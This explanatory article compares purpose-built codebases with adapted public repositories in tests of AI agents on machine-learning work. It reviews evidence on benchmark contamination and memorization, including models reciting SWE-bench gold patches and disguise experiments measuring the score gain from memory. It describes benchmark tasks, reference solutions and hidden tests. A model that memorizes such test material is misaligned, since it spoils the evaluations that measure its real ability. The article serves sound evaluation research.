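# Bespoke codebases and adapted open-source repositories in tests of AI systems on machine-learning work

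## What is the choice between a bespoke codebase and an adapted repository?

AI developers and outside researchers test how well AI systems can do machine-learning research and engineering, such as training models, making training more efficient, or improving on a published method. The system under test is usually an *agent*, a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, editing code and running programs. Most of these tests give the agent a codebase to start from. Test builders can write a *bespoke* (or purpose-built) codebase for the test, or they can make an *adapted repository* by taking a real project's repository (its folder of code with the history of changes) and freezing, cutting, breaking or extending it until it poses a task. A real project resembles the work people do, but a model may have read it during training. Newly written code can't have been in the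 model's training data, but it may be smaller and tidier than a real project's code.

### The parts of a task

People and agents both try to make training runs faster without losing accuracy. The best-known version of this task is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, as fast as possible on one machine with eight H100s (Nvidia's AI chips). Timing stops when the model's cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls to 3.28 on held-back text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The record began at 45 minutes. By February 2026 it was 96.8 seconds, and an AI system then cut it to 95.2, mostly by refining code that runs directly on the chips, according to *Aster* (2026).

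*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns the successive records into 19 tasks for agents, each with the same parts as nearly any machine-learning task. The instructions give the goal and sometimes a hint about what the next record-holder changed, in the form of pseudocode, a description, or a short mock paper. The starting code is the script that held the previous record. The data are FineWeb. The hardware budget is the eight-chip machine, with at most 60 minutes for each script the agent tries and 20 hours in all. The scorer runs the agent's script and measures how long it takes to reach the target loss, so a script that trains quickly but never reaches that loss records no time. The *reference solution*, the known good answer to a task, is the script that set the next record.

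Zhao and colleagues also use the reference solution to scale the agent's score, dividing the seconds the agent saved by the seconds the next human record saved. If the old script takes 180 seconds, the next record 160 and the agent's script 170, the agent has recovered half of the speedup.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) defines a task as a triple (R, T, g) of a starter repository, a task description and a grader, with an optional budget for time and for fees for calling the model. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a reference solution that passes every check proves that the task can be solved and that the scorer works. Anthropic also attributes a score to the model and its harness together. The harness is the program that carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results.

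Some of the vocabulary and much of the evidence in this area come from general software engineering. The standard example is SWE-bench, which draws on twelve open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each problem pairs a resolved issue with the code change that resolved it. That original change serves as the reference solution and is called the *gold patch*. *Hidden tests*, which the agent cannot see, score its work. Some fail on the old code and must pass after the fix, and others already pass and must continue to pass. The *pass rate*, or pass@1, is the share of tasks that an agent solves in a single attempt.

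Hidden tests can be wrong. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem subset that engineers had screened. It found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement, are broken. Machine-learning tasks more often have a scorer like the speedrun's, which measures a quantity and compares it with a threshold.

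### Two sources for the starting code

A test-builder who wants a training-speed task could take a record script from the speedrun's public repository, as Zhao and colleagues did. The agent then gets unmodified code that many people have already tuned. The same repository also contains the next record's script.

Alternatively, the builder could write a new training program with its own names and deliberate inefficiencies, along with a private reference solution. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes the closest well-documented case, a hiring test at Anthropic. Hume wrote a simulator of an imaginary AI chip and a slow program for job candidates to speed up on it. The score is the number of clock cycles the program takes. Hume also ran Anthropic's models on the test.

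Adapting an existing repository is meant to preserve *realism*, which is how closely a task resembles the work whose difficulty it is meant to indicate. Realism therefore depends on which work the task represents. For example, a tiny program on an invented chip may be a good stand-in for optimising one routine but a poor one for finding that routine in a large, messy project.

### What a model may already know

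*Contamination* is the presence of a task, its solution or close relatives of them in a model's training data. *Memorization* is a model's ability to reproduce specific training content. Contamination makes memorization possible but does not prove it, and it can affect test results even without memorization. OpenAI compares contamination to showing students the problems and solutions before an exam. Even if they don't memorize the answers, they will do better than students who never saw them.

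"The model has seen the repository" can mean several things, and new starting code affects them differently.

The most damaging kind of prior knowledge is knowledge of the solution. OpenAI found that models can recite some of the reference solutions ("gold patches") in SWE-bench Verified almost word for word. For the speedrun, the equivalent would be reciting the next record's script. Zhao and colleagues accept that their models may have seen those scripts in training, though neither of the two they checked, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, accurately reproduced the human speedups.

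*Repository familiarity* is knowledge of a project's names, layout and conventions, but not of the solution. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, isolate it by changing how a project looks while keeping what it does. Their software consistently renames the project's own classes and files (`QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`), shuffles the order of definitions within files, and rewrites the code near the bug in an equivalent form. For changes to the code itself, it keeps a variant only if the features that worked before still work and the bug is still there. An agent can then no longer find its way by remembered names, but the code still contains everything it needs.

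Familiarity with a repository can be hard to separate from knowledge of a solution. For one problem in Django, a popular web framework, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem statement doesn't specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 dated the parameter to around the right Django release. This knowledge of the project's history is also part of the answer.

Common implementation patterns are not specific to one project. In *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), an agent working on the speedrun sped up its script with a custom routine for the chips, a compiled training step and a learning-rate warm-up (small steps at first, then larger ones). These standard techniques would suit almost any training script. Hume saw the same thing on his invented chip, when Claude Opus 4.5 solved a new problem he had written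 about rearranging data without memory clashes. In hindsight he attributed this to training data, since engineers on many platforms have struggled with that problem.

A model may also have read about a published method and its reported result. For example, the speedrun gave rise to Muon, an optimizer (the rule that updates a model's weights during training) that other researchers have since shown helps with much larger models. A model that has read about Muon can try to write it into code it has never seen. The hints in Zhao and colleagues' tasks give a rough idea of how much such knowledge helps, and suggest that a description is less useful than a working implementation. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. With pseudocode, o3-mini recovered about 40%, and with all three kinds of hint up to 46%. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint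 than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and produced broken code. These are 2025 models, and a hint in the prompt is easier to use than something half-remembered from training.

Telling a model only what score is possible can help it. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped working on Hume's test because it believed it couldn't get around a memory limit. After Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found the trick.

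When the code is new, remembering the original solution or repository no longer helps an agent, because the change it remembers doesn't fit and the names it remembers aren't there. Knowing common patterns still helps, but less, because the agent has to work out where they apply. Unless the problem is also new, the agent can still use what it knows of the published method and result. In *Scientist World* (2026), for example, AI "builder" agents turn papers into research environments and write the method from scratch when a paper has no released code, so the code is new but the method was already public.

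Another option is to give the agent the published method. In *MLS-Bench*, by Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), the starting code includes the strongest established method they could reproduce. The agent has to improve on it, so recalling a known method is unlikely to be enough.

### The routes from public to private

Besides writing a bespoke codebase or adapting a public repository, test-builders can use a public repository unchanged. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) gives the agent a research paper, the paper's unmodified repository, the data and the published score, which the agent must beat.

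Other builders remove part of the repository. Garikaparthi and colleagues remove a paper's method and keep the data, the evaluation scripts and the weaker methods it was compared with. They then check that restoring the method reproduces the paper's scores, and that no hint of it remains in what the agent gets. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) deletes a paper's contribution but leaves the missing functions declared and called, so it is clear which functions the agent must write. A separate judge holds the deleted code as the reference solution, along with test workloads that the agent never sees. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) changes only the instructions. It rewrites real code changes as role-played requests so that a web search for the wording finds nothing, though the original change may still be in a model's training data.

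A test can also leave public code unchanged and invent the task. Nearly all of the 100 general software tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) require new changes to public projects. Vrdoljak and colleagues forbid basing a task on a bug that someone has already fixed in public, and they keep 76 of the tasks unreleased. These private tasks mostly use public code, unlike tasks on private repositories, where the code itself was never public. The commercial portion of SWE-Bench Pro, which Vrdoljak and colleagues mention as a defence against contamination, uses private repositories.

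A third option is to give the agent no starting codebase. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) supplies a problem, a dataset and a metric but no baseline code, and the agent has 24 hours on one GPU to beat the best published result.

| Route | Example | What the model may have seen | What realism remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public repository as it stands | Moukpe and colleagues | The code, its names and layout, the paper, and any improvements others have published since | The real project, faults included |
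| Public repository with part deleted or rewritten | Garikaparthi and colleagues; Mang and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | The original version, including the deleted part; renaming hides the familiar surface but not the method | Most of the real code, and a problem its authors did face; a visible gap shows the agent where to work |
| Original task inside a public repository | Vrdoljak and colleagues | The repository, but not the solution | Real code, with a request written for the test |
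| Private repository | Commercial portion of SWE-Bench Pro | Common patterns and published methods; the code only if it has leaked | Real code and history, which outsiders cannot inspect |
| Small codebase written for the test | Hume | Common patterns and published methods; the code only after release | The core problem can be real; size, history and clutter are mostly missing |
| Empty workspace | Lupidi and colleagues | The dataset, published methods and scores, and other people's solutions | Building from nothing is real work; working in someone else's code is missing |

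The order reflects only the starting code, so a task in the last row, which starts with an empty workspace, can still pose a public problem. Many of these tasks come from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, where entrants discuss their winning solutions publicly. *MLE-STAR* (2025) acknowledges that a model could have memorized such a discussion and followed it. To address this, *ML2B* (2025) adds ten closed competitions, run by university courses or small organisations, that have no public solutions or forum threads.

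Whether a model is familiar with a public repository also depends on when the repository appeared. A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing, so the model will have seen little or nothing of a repository released later. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose papers from 2025 for this reason. The same task loses this protection as developers train newer models with later cutoffs.

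### What is particular to machine-learning tasks

SWE-bench draws on large, long-lived projects with extensive tests. Research code is often a by-product of a paper, and nobody may have run it since. Moukpe and colleagues started from about 380 candidate papers with public code and ended with 48 tasks. Their checkers had 15 to 20 minutes per repository to install the software and find the data. They rejected any project with missing modules, inaccessible data, training that would not start or training that would take more than 24 hours. So even repositories used as they stand have been filtered. Research code can also be compact. The speedrun's starting code is a single training script, though it is tens of thousands of tokens long. Findings about how agents navigate or remember large projects such as Django may not carry over to research code like this.

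A research method usually exists as both code and a paper, so deleting the code still leaves the paper and any surveys and blog posts that repeat it. An ordinary bug fix is described nowhere outside the code, or at most in a line of the release notes. Methods from the NanoGPT speedrun are partly an exception. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that many of the improvements from those three months had appeared nowhere outside the competition's repository.

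Scoring takes computing time because testing whether a change worked means training the model. One pass through all 140 of Lyu and colleagues' tasks takes 704.7 hours on an H100, and they offer a 30-task subset that takes 99.2 hours. Agent runs in Zhao and colleagues' study averaged about ten hours on eight H100s. This pushes builders towards small models and short training runs, which makes the tests somewhat less realistic however the code was obtained.

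Results also vary from run to run. An agent makes different choices on each attempt, as it would on any software task, but training is also partly random, so the same script with a different random seed can give a slightly different model. Lyu and colleagues therefore require several seeds wherever a task's scores vary appreciably. Garikaparthi and colleagues ran a GPT-5 agent three times on each of five tasks, and it beat the supplied baselines in one run out of 15. That run also beat the published method, which came from a paper that a leading conference had singled out. A single attempt per task would probably have missed that run, or else made the agent look far more capable than it was. The problem is worse where the gains are small. The February speedrun record improved on the previous one by 1.6 seconds, and a scorer can credit a gain that small only if repeated runs of the same script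 differ by less.

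## How much do models remember of public repositories?

Researchers mainly test what a model remembers of a public project in two ways. They ask it for the text of a known fix, or they ask it questions it shouldn't be able to answer without having seen the project and compare its score with its score on projects it probably knows less well. Nearly all of this work uses SWE-bench Verified. Only one of that benchmark's twelve projects, scikit-learn, is a machine-learning library, and it is far larger and more widely used than the code behind a typical research paper.

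### Asking for the fix

In OpenAI's February 2026 analysis of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the benchmark's tasks over 15 turns. GPT-5 had each task's ID, description, gold patch and hidden tests. After every reply, it could reword its instructions, ask something different, or write the first words of the model's answer for it to continue. A judge model then graded how much new information about the task the answers had revealed, from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 could have given away the answer in its questions, so a second judge checked the strong cases for that.

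All three models could reproduce gold patches, or exact details of the task descriptions, for some tasks. OpenAI did not publish a count, so the probe doesn't show how large the problem is. The results also can't be used to rank the models, since OpenAI left out reasoning models and warns that the three probably differ in capability.

One published example concerns Django's login code, which queried the database for a user even when the caller had supplied no username. GPT-5.2 got the task's ID and a fragment of the description ("shouldn't make a database query when username is None"), in a prompt that presented the exercise as a memory game. The model named the right file and function and wrote the new check, `if username is None or password is None`, followed by a return. A programmer who knows Django could get most of that from the fragment. The password check is harder to explain, because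 the fragment doesn't mention passwords.

OpenAI describes this as the exact gold patch, which slightly overstates the match. GPT-5.2 recalled the check but put it at the top of the function. The real fix has it two lines further down, after the code that looks for a username supplied under another name, such as an email address. With the check at the top, a call that supplied only an email address and a password would return too early, and the login would fail.

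Gemini 3 Flash produced the clearest example, because its prompt contained no clue except the task's ID. It gave the gist of the task description (Django accepted usernames that end in a newline) and the corrected pattern for both classes involved, with line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a four-line condition from Astropy, an astronomy library, and the comment above it. But the fix was to delete that condition, so the quoted lines were already in Astropy before the bug was fixed. The model had therefore learned the file, but it may not have learned the fix.

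Chen and colleagues do report rates from a similar test, in which people revealed each description a piece at a time and judged the models' replies. Every model tested showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. Developers have started to act on results like these. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened SWE-bench Verified and two related sets for signs of memorization when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the flagged problems out of its headline scores.

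A successful probe is good evidence that the model was exposed to the repository, at least when the prompt didn't contain the answer, but a failed probe is weak evidence because another turn or different wording might have worked. Neither result shows whether the memory helps an agent fix a bug, since agents given that task aren't prompted with a memory game.

In OpenAI's analysis, the best evidence of what models remember comes from ordinary test runs. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One was a Django problem whose hidden tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description doesn't mention. OpenAI traces the model's knowledge of the parameter to Django's release notes. If that is right, the model didn't need to remember the gold patch, because public documentation supplied the name.

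Having seen a fix in training doesn't help an agent much if it doesn't recognise when to apply it. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the ten leading agents of October 2025 kept failing, even though the fixes were very probably in the models' training data. In 16 of the 30, the main trouble was finding the bug. For one Django time-zone bug, the whole fix was a small change to one function, but the agent rewrote a different function in a different file.

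### Guessing the file from the bug report

The other kind of test gives a model a bug report and asks which file needs changing, without showing it any code or a list of files. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, ran this test on ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic, counting an answer as correct if it named any file changed in the real fix. The newest model came out in May 2025, so the figures are dated, but later studies still use them as a starting point.

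The models got 60–76% right on SWE-bench Verified, 57–71% on 200 other tasks from the original SWE-bench, and 50–68% on 217 mostly newer issues from the same twelve projects. On 245 tasks from seven other popular projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, no model got above 53%. Liang and colleagues think the decline within the twelve projects suggests that the models remember particular tasks, and the further decline outside them suggests that the models know those twelve projects unusually well.

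Some of the gap could come from easier clues. Liang and colleagues removed the most obvious ones by dropping every issue that mentions a file path or an import, which excluded 27% of the Verified tasks and 26% of those from the seven other projects, and the pattern remained. But an issue can point to a file in other ways, such as by quoting an error message. OpenAI's engineers also chose the Verified tasks from 1,699 problems partly because their descriptions were clear, which should make the right file easier to guess even for a model that has never seen the task.

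Liang and colleagues also deleted the functions that the real fix had changed and asked the model to write them again, given the rest of the file and the issue. They measured what share of the model's five-token sequences also appeared in the real code. The highest overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on the seven other projects. This is better evidence of memorized text than the file guesses are, because a clear bug report helps a model find a file but doesn't determine the wording of a function.

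They also gave models the lines just before each changed passage and let them continue. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. It's hard to know how many of these matches any good model would have produced without remembering the code, because a changed passage can be a single line and Liang and colleagues didn't run this test on other projects.

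The most quoted figures come from Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*. They tested Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, also old models, and scored them more strictly, counting an answer as correct only if it included every file that the real fix changed. Claude 3.5 did this for 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and for about 12% of 500 BeetleBox issues from five other popular Python projects (Ansible, Airflow, PostHog, LocalStack and LangChain). They also used recent tasks from SWE-rebench, which its maintainers update regularly, and repeated every test with the project's list of file names in the prompt.

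| Tasks given to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | All files, issue text only | At least one file, issue text only | All files, with file list | At least one file, with file list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 65% | 73% | 76% | 84% |
| BeetleBox (500) | 12% | 43% | 21% | 69% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 (109) | 17% | 35% | 43% | 87% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 (50) | 12% | 34% | 28% | 74% |

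The gap between 65% on SWE-bench Verified and 12% on BeetleBox for finding every correct file overstates what the model remembers. When one correct file is enough, the scores are 73% and 43%. The gap probably narrows because fixes in SWE-bench Verified are small. In *SHERLOC*, Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) count only 71 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified as changing more than one file. A model that finds one correct file there has usually found them all, as happened in about nine in ten of the successes in the table. On BeetleBox this happened in fewer than three in ten, presumably because those fixes are spread over more files. Prathifkumar and colleagues instead interpret the stricter score as a sign of memory, since a model might find one file by luck but is unlikely to find them all.

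In the last column, where Claude could see the file names, it did as well on the January 2025 tasks as on SWE-bench Verified, at least at finding one correct file. Part of its advantage on SWE-bench Verified's twelve projects therefore came from already knowing their file names. This is familiarity with the repositories, which doesn't require any memory of the tasks.

Prathifkumar and colleagues argue that the file-guessing task should be "logically impossible" with so little context. The best evidence against that is from Tamoyan and colleagues, who gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, only the issue text from SWE-bench Verified, with every file and module path masked. The model's first guess still recovered 58% of the files on average. They read 50 of its successes and found that it relied on well-known function names and on error messages that only one module produces. They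 conclude that the model knows the libraries well, and do not treat the result as direct evidence that it has memorized the tasks. That seems the right reading of most file-guessing results. When the same model could also search the repository, with the paths still masked, it reached 80%.

### Looking for the project instead of the patch

Comparing a model's patch with the original is a poor test of memory, as Wu and colleagues point out. A model may write the same patch without remembering it, because the issue suggests the fix. In one task from Flask, a web framework, the issue requests a `ValueError` for empty names, and the fix is two lines that raise one. A model may also remember the idea of a fix but write it differently, especially after a long session of editing and testing. SWE Atlas reports that its agents' passing solutions did not look like copies of the original changes, but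 acknowledges that this doesn't rule out contamination or memorization.

Wu and colleagues look for traces of the whole project instead. They search the repository for snippets that recur in it, because models memorize repeated text more readily. From each snippet they pick a word that is rare in other projects and hard to guess from the lines before it. They show the model those lines and count a hit if it supplies the word. Some hits will be guesses, so they need an estimate, P₀, of how often a model gets the word right for a project it has never seen. If a model scores k hits on n prompts, the probability of doing at least that well by guessing is

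p = Σ C(n, i) · P₀^i · (1 − P₀)^(n − i), summed over i from k to n.

Suppose there are 20 prompts and P₀, the chance of a hit by guessing, is 0.1. Guessing would produce two hits on average, and six or more only about 1% of the time, so six hits would be fairly strong evidence that the project was in the training data. The version used in practice also gives more weight to rarer and less predictable words. The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but code from one project never quite is, so near-duplicates are removed to reduce the problem.

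The test was validated on three older code models because their training data, The Stack v2, is public and the right answers could be looked up. It separated the SWE-bench Verified projects from 100 newer ones almost perfectly. On the closed models behind leading agents, it flagged every project in SWE-bench Verified and in a second set of Java projects as part of the training data (p < 0.05).

To judge individual tasks rather than whole projects, Wu and colleagues count a task as contaminated if its fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. They check only the project's history and never query the model, so the label doesn't show whether the model learned the fix, only that it could have. Exposure is the norm by this standard, since The Stack v2 contains all twelve SWE-bench Verified projects and about 79% of the fixes.

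Newer models can still recall a good deal. *Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu et al., 2026) asks 528 questions about ten of the twelve projects, such as where a function is called or why a module is structured a certain way. Four 2026 models answered them without access to the code, and then with the code but no documentation or comments. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for accuracy, completeness and specificity. Average scores ranged from 0.44 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) to 0.56 (Claude Opus 4.6) without the code, and from 0.77 to 0.89 with it.

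Those closed-book scores look high, but an answer can earn points for specificity by naming plausible files and functions, and the set included no obscure project to show how a model scores on code it has never seen. On another 100 questions drawn from the documentation, the closed-book scores were higher, from 0.56 to 0.68. That fits the `edit_only` case, since models seem to remember what people have written about a project better than the details of its code. Verbatim recall of code also varies a lot between current models. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had agents rebuild public projects from a specification. More than half of Claude Fable 5's code overlapped with the original in 30 of 186 tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol's overlap never exceeded 15%.

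### Obscure projects and research code

Models seem to remember less popular projects less well, which matters to test-builders who want to adapt research repositories, since most of these have few users and few copies. In Tamoyan and colleagues' test with masked paths, the model recovered 85% of the files for scikit-learn and 88% for requests, a widely used library for fetching web pages, but only 33% for pylint and seaborn. Some of these projects contribute few tasks, so the percentages are rough, and pylint and seaborn are not obscure. But project size doesn't explain the difference. In Zhang and colleagues' snapshots, seaborn has 151 Python files and scikit-learn has 993, so a model guessing at random would do better on seaborn.

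In Wu and colleagues' validation, their test also detected 88–100% of the 17 Java projects in Defects4J, an old and much-studied set of bugs, but only 79–83% of the 171 projects in GrowingBugs, a broader set, although nearly all of those were in the training data too. Repetition also matters a great deal. When Wu and colleagues stopped requiring that a snippet recur within its project, the test's detection rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 100% to 43%. Even for famous projects, models are bad at reproducing distinctive words they have seen only once. A small research repository with one copy online should therefore leave a fainter trace than Django, although this is an extrapolation from older models and ordinary software.

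Choosing an obscure or new repository gives less protection against memorisation when its code isn't original. Wu and colleagues ran their test on 580 repositories created in the last three months of 2023, after the stated training cutoffs of the three models they used. The test flagged 68 to 82 of them, depending on the model, or 12–14% (reported as about 15%). Up to 29 of these could be due to chance, given the 5% threshold. The rest appear to be new repositories that contain older material. One flagged for all three models collects several Java teaching projects, and a project of the same name with similar content had been on GitHub since 2018. Research code probably has the same weakness, since people often begin a project by copying someone else's training script.

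Direct measurements on machine-learning repositories are scarce. Builders of these tests have mostly chosen papers by date and left recall unmeasured. *Paper2Code* (2025) takes 90 papers from three leading 2024 conferences and argues that contamination is unlikely because the main models it tested had a cutoff of October 2023. *SciReplicate-Bench* (2025), with 100 tasks from the repositories of 36 language-processing papers, also relies on choosing papers from 2024. Such arguments can hold for the models available at the time, but they soon stop holding for newer ones. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's current models and Grok 4.7 have June 2026 cutoffs, so a task that postdates them can be only a few months old. DeepSeek, Qwen and some other developers state no cutoff at all. Even a stated cutoff may cover only part of the training. Nemotron 3 Ultra's main training data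 end in September 2025, but the data for its later training stage run to May 2026.

The ideal test would compare agents' performance on research code from before and after a model's cutoff. The closest result comes from social science. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code completed 93.3% of tasks from papers published before its April 2025 cutoff and 96.2% from later ones. Codex, with a cutoff of May 2024, completed 62.9% and 62.5%. Neither comparison shows any sign that memory helped. That is mildly reassuring about research code in general, but remembering a better method could help an agent far more when the task is to improve on a machine-learning method than when it is to reproduce a published analysis. Zhao and colleagues' check on the NanoGPT speedrun is closer to the subject. Two models failed to reproduce the record scripts' speedups accurately,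 but the check covers only one repository and models from early 2025.

The published evidence doesn't settle how much a current model remembers of any particular machine-learning repository. Test-builders can check for themselves, because most of the checks need only text output from the model. They could ask it to name the repository's files, continue distinctive passages, and write the deleted method without seeing the code. They would also need to ask the same questions about a comparable repository that has never been public, to tell memory from good guesses.

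## How much does remembering a repository raise the score?

A model can remember a repository and still gain nothing from that memory on a particular task. To measure the gain, researchers have to keep the model from using its memory, leave the task the same, and see how far the score falls. Chen and colleagues have made the most thorough attempt. Their software, SchrodingerRepo, disguises the repositories in SWE-bench Verified so that the programs look unfamiliar but behave as before and contain the same bugs.

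### The disguised repository

The experiment began with the staged recall test described earlier, to check that the models had something to forget. Each model first saw the task's ID and a few pieces of the issue description, but not the code, the fix or the tests. People graded how much each reply recalled, on a scale that went from nothing to names of files and functions, then the logic of the fix, then lines of the patch or details of the tests. After each reply, they either revealed another piece of the description or asked for something more concrete.

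The rates above, over 65% for any leakage and over 18% for the patch or the tests, suggest that models remember where a problem was and roughly what the fix did more often than they remember the text of the fix. Both rates probably include some correct guesses, because the test has no control group of projects the models had never seen and guessing gets easier as the pieces accumulate.

The disguise renames, reorders and rewrites code as described earlier, and also rewords the issue. One language model rewrites the issue, a second checks that no requirement is missing, and an engineer reviews the result. For the renaming, a translator between the agent and the repository splits the project's own names into parts and replaces each part consistently, so if "Query" becomes "Ledger" in one name, it does in all of them. The agent reads and types the new names, and its commands run on the real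 code. Names from Python or outside libraries stay the same.

Chen and colleagues ran four models in the same simple harness, with at most 250 actions per task. They made three disguised versions of each task and averaged the results. They ran Gemini on only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage in the recall test. The table gives pass rates in per cent.

| Model | Original | Reworded | Renamed | Reordered | Rewritten | All four |
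|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7 | – | – | – | – | 42.3 |

The full disguise lowered the models' scores by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points. Renaming caused most of the drop, and for DeepSeek it lowered the score as much alone as all four changes did together. Part of the reason may be that renaming covers the whole repository. To save computing time, the software reorders and rewrites only the files or passages that the real fix touches, so those two changes alter much less of the code. Rewording had almost no effect, which suggests that rephrasing a public task does little to protect it.

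Gemini's score fell the most, and the 300 tasks it was tested on were the most leaked, as we would expect if remembering the repositories had raised its score. But nobody ran Gemini on the other 200 tasks, so it may simply do badly on disguised tasks, leaked or not.

The agents also took about twice as many actions. DeepSeek's average rose from 46 per task to 100, and GPT-5.4-mini's from 11 to 20. For both models, more than 80% of the extra actions (83.6% and 81.6%) were exploration, such as listing directories, searching, reading, and running small pieces of code to see what they do. Very few were editing or testing. DeepSeek explored more, partly by running code, and lost 6.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini mostly read and searched, took far fewer actions, and lost 11.2. It looks as if an agent can make up for much of the lost familiarity by working harder, so the measured loss depends partly on how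 much effort the agent makes or is allowed to make.

In one example, a display method that Django generates for certain fields was overwriting one that the user had written. In the original repository, the agent searched for `get_.*_display` in the right directory, found the code that installs the method, and added a check, taking 37 actions. In the disguised version, the method was named `render_%s_label` and the code was in a folder called `storage_engine`. The agent listed files, searched the source and the tests, and built a small reproduction of the bug to confirm what it had found. It submitted the same patch after 217 actions, close to the limit.

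The pattern also holds for questions about code. On 144 questions about three public projects outside SWE-bench, the full disguise lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score from 70.4 to 65.7. DeepSeek's score fell only from 73.0 to 72.4, but the model took 43% more actions. Renaming again accounted for most of the effect.

### Is the disguise itself an obstacle?

A disguise can also lower the score by making the code harder for anyone to understand. `QuerySet` is a clearer name than `LedgerSuite` for a set of database queries, even to a programmer who has never heard of Django.

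Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RepoMirage*, show how large this effect can be. They also changed SWE-bench Verified repositories without changing what the code does, but they did so to make agents read more widely. They replaced direct imports with a chain of four intermediate files, renamed the file that needed fixing and put near-copies of it alongside, and moved constants into separate data files. The average pass rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Li and colleagues interpret the fall as weakness in reasoning across files. Memory isn't needed to explain it, since the extra imports would also slow down an agent that had never seen the repository.

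A fall of 6 to 14 points on disguised code can't be attributed to memory unless something else rules out added difficulty. Chen and colleagues have a good way to check this. They apply the same disguise to tasks that the model can't remember, where the score should also fall if the disguise makes code harder. GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.27% of 110 tasks created after its release, both with and without the disguise. They conclude that the disguise removes familiar cues without making the tasks harder.

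How much can 110 tasks support? The relevant quantity is the fall on old tasks minus the fall on new ones:

(46.8 − 35.6) − (17.27 − 17.27) = 11.2 points.

If every run is an independent draw, a pass rate p on n tasks has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the variances of the four rates add up:

0.468 × 0.532/500 + 0.356 × 0.644/500 + 2 × 0.1727 × 0.8273/110 ≈ 0.0036.

The standard error is the square root of this, about 6 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 11.7 points. The 95% interval for the difference is therefore −0.5 to 22.9 points, which just includes zero. Almost three quarters of the variance comes from the 110 new tasks.

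This calculation is too pessimistic, because the same tasks appear with and without the disguise. Many are so easy or so hard for the model that the result is the same either way, and those tasks add no noise to the comparison. Only the tasks that flip matter. If the agent solves b tasks only in the original and c tasks only in disguise, the fall is (b − c)/n and its variance is

[b + c − (b − c)²/n]/n².

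On the old tasks, 11.2 points is a net loss of 56 tasks, but the pass rates alone don't determine how many tasks changed from pass to fail and how many from fail to pass. If 86 were lost and 30 gained, and five of the new tasks changed in each direction, the 95% margin would shrink from 11.7 points to about 7, and the difference would be clearly above zero. Fewer changes would narrow the margin further. Averaging over three disguised versions also removes some of the noise, so the 11.2-point difference is probably real.

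The low starting rate is a bigger problem for the inference. The model solved only 19 of the 110 new tasks (17.27%), so it had few successes to lose. On the old tasks, it lost 56 of 234 successes, or 24%, when the code was disguised. The same proportional loss on the new tasks would be four or five successes. With ten flips in total, chance alone moves the count by about three tasks in either direction (the square root of ten), so finding no change is unsurprising even if the disguise hurts new tasks as much, proportionally, as old ones. The test could detect a fall of 11 points on new tasks, but the model would have to lose almost two thirds of its 19 successes to fall that far.

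The step counts are better evidence because they have no floor. The disguise increased GPT-5.4-mini's actions by 76% on the old tasks and 8% on the new ones, and the amount of text it read by 255% and 22%. If unhelpful names were the whole problem, they should have slowed the agent down about as much in the new repositories. Chen and colleagues also report that, among the new tasks, the extra work was greater in old and widely used projects, which the model is more likely to have seen. But such projects also tend to be larger, and bad names slow an agent down more in a large project.

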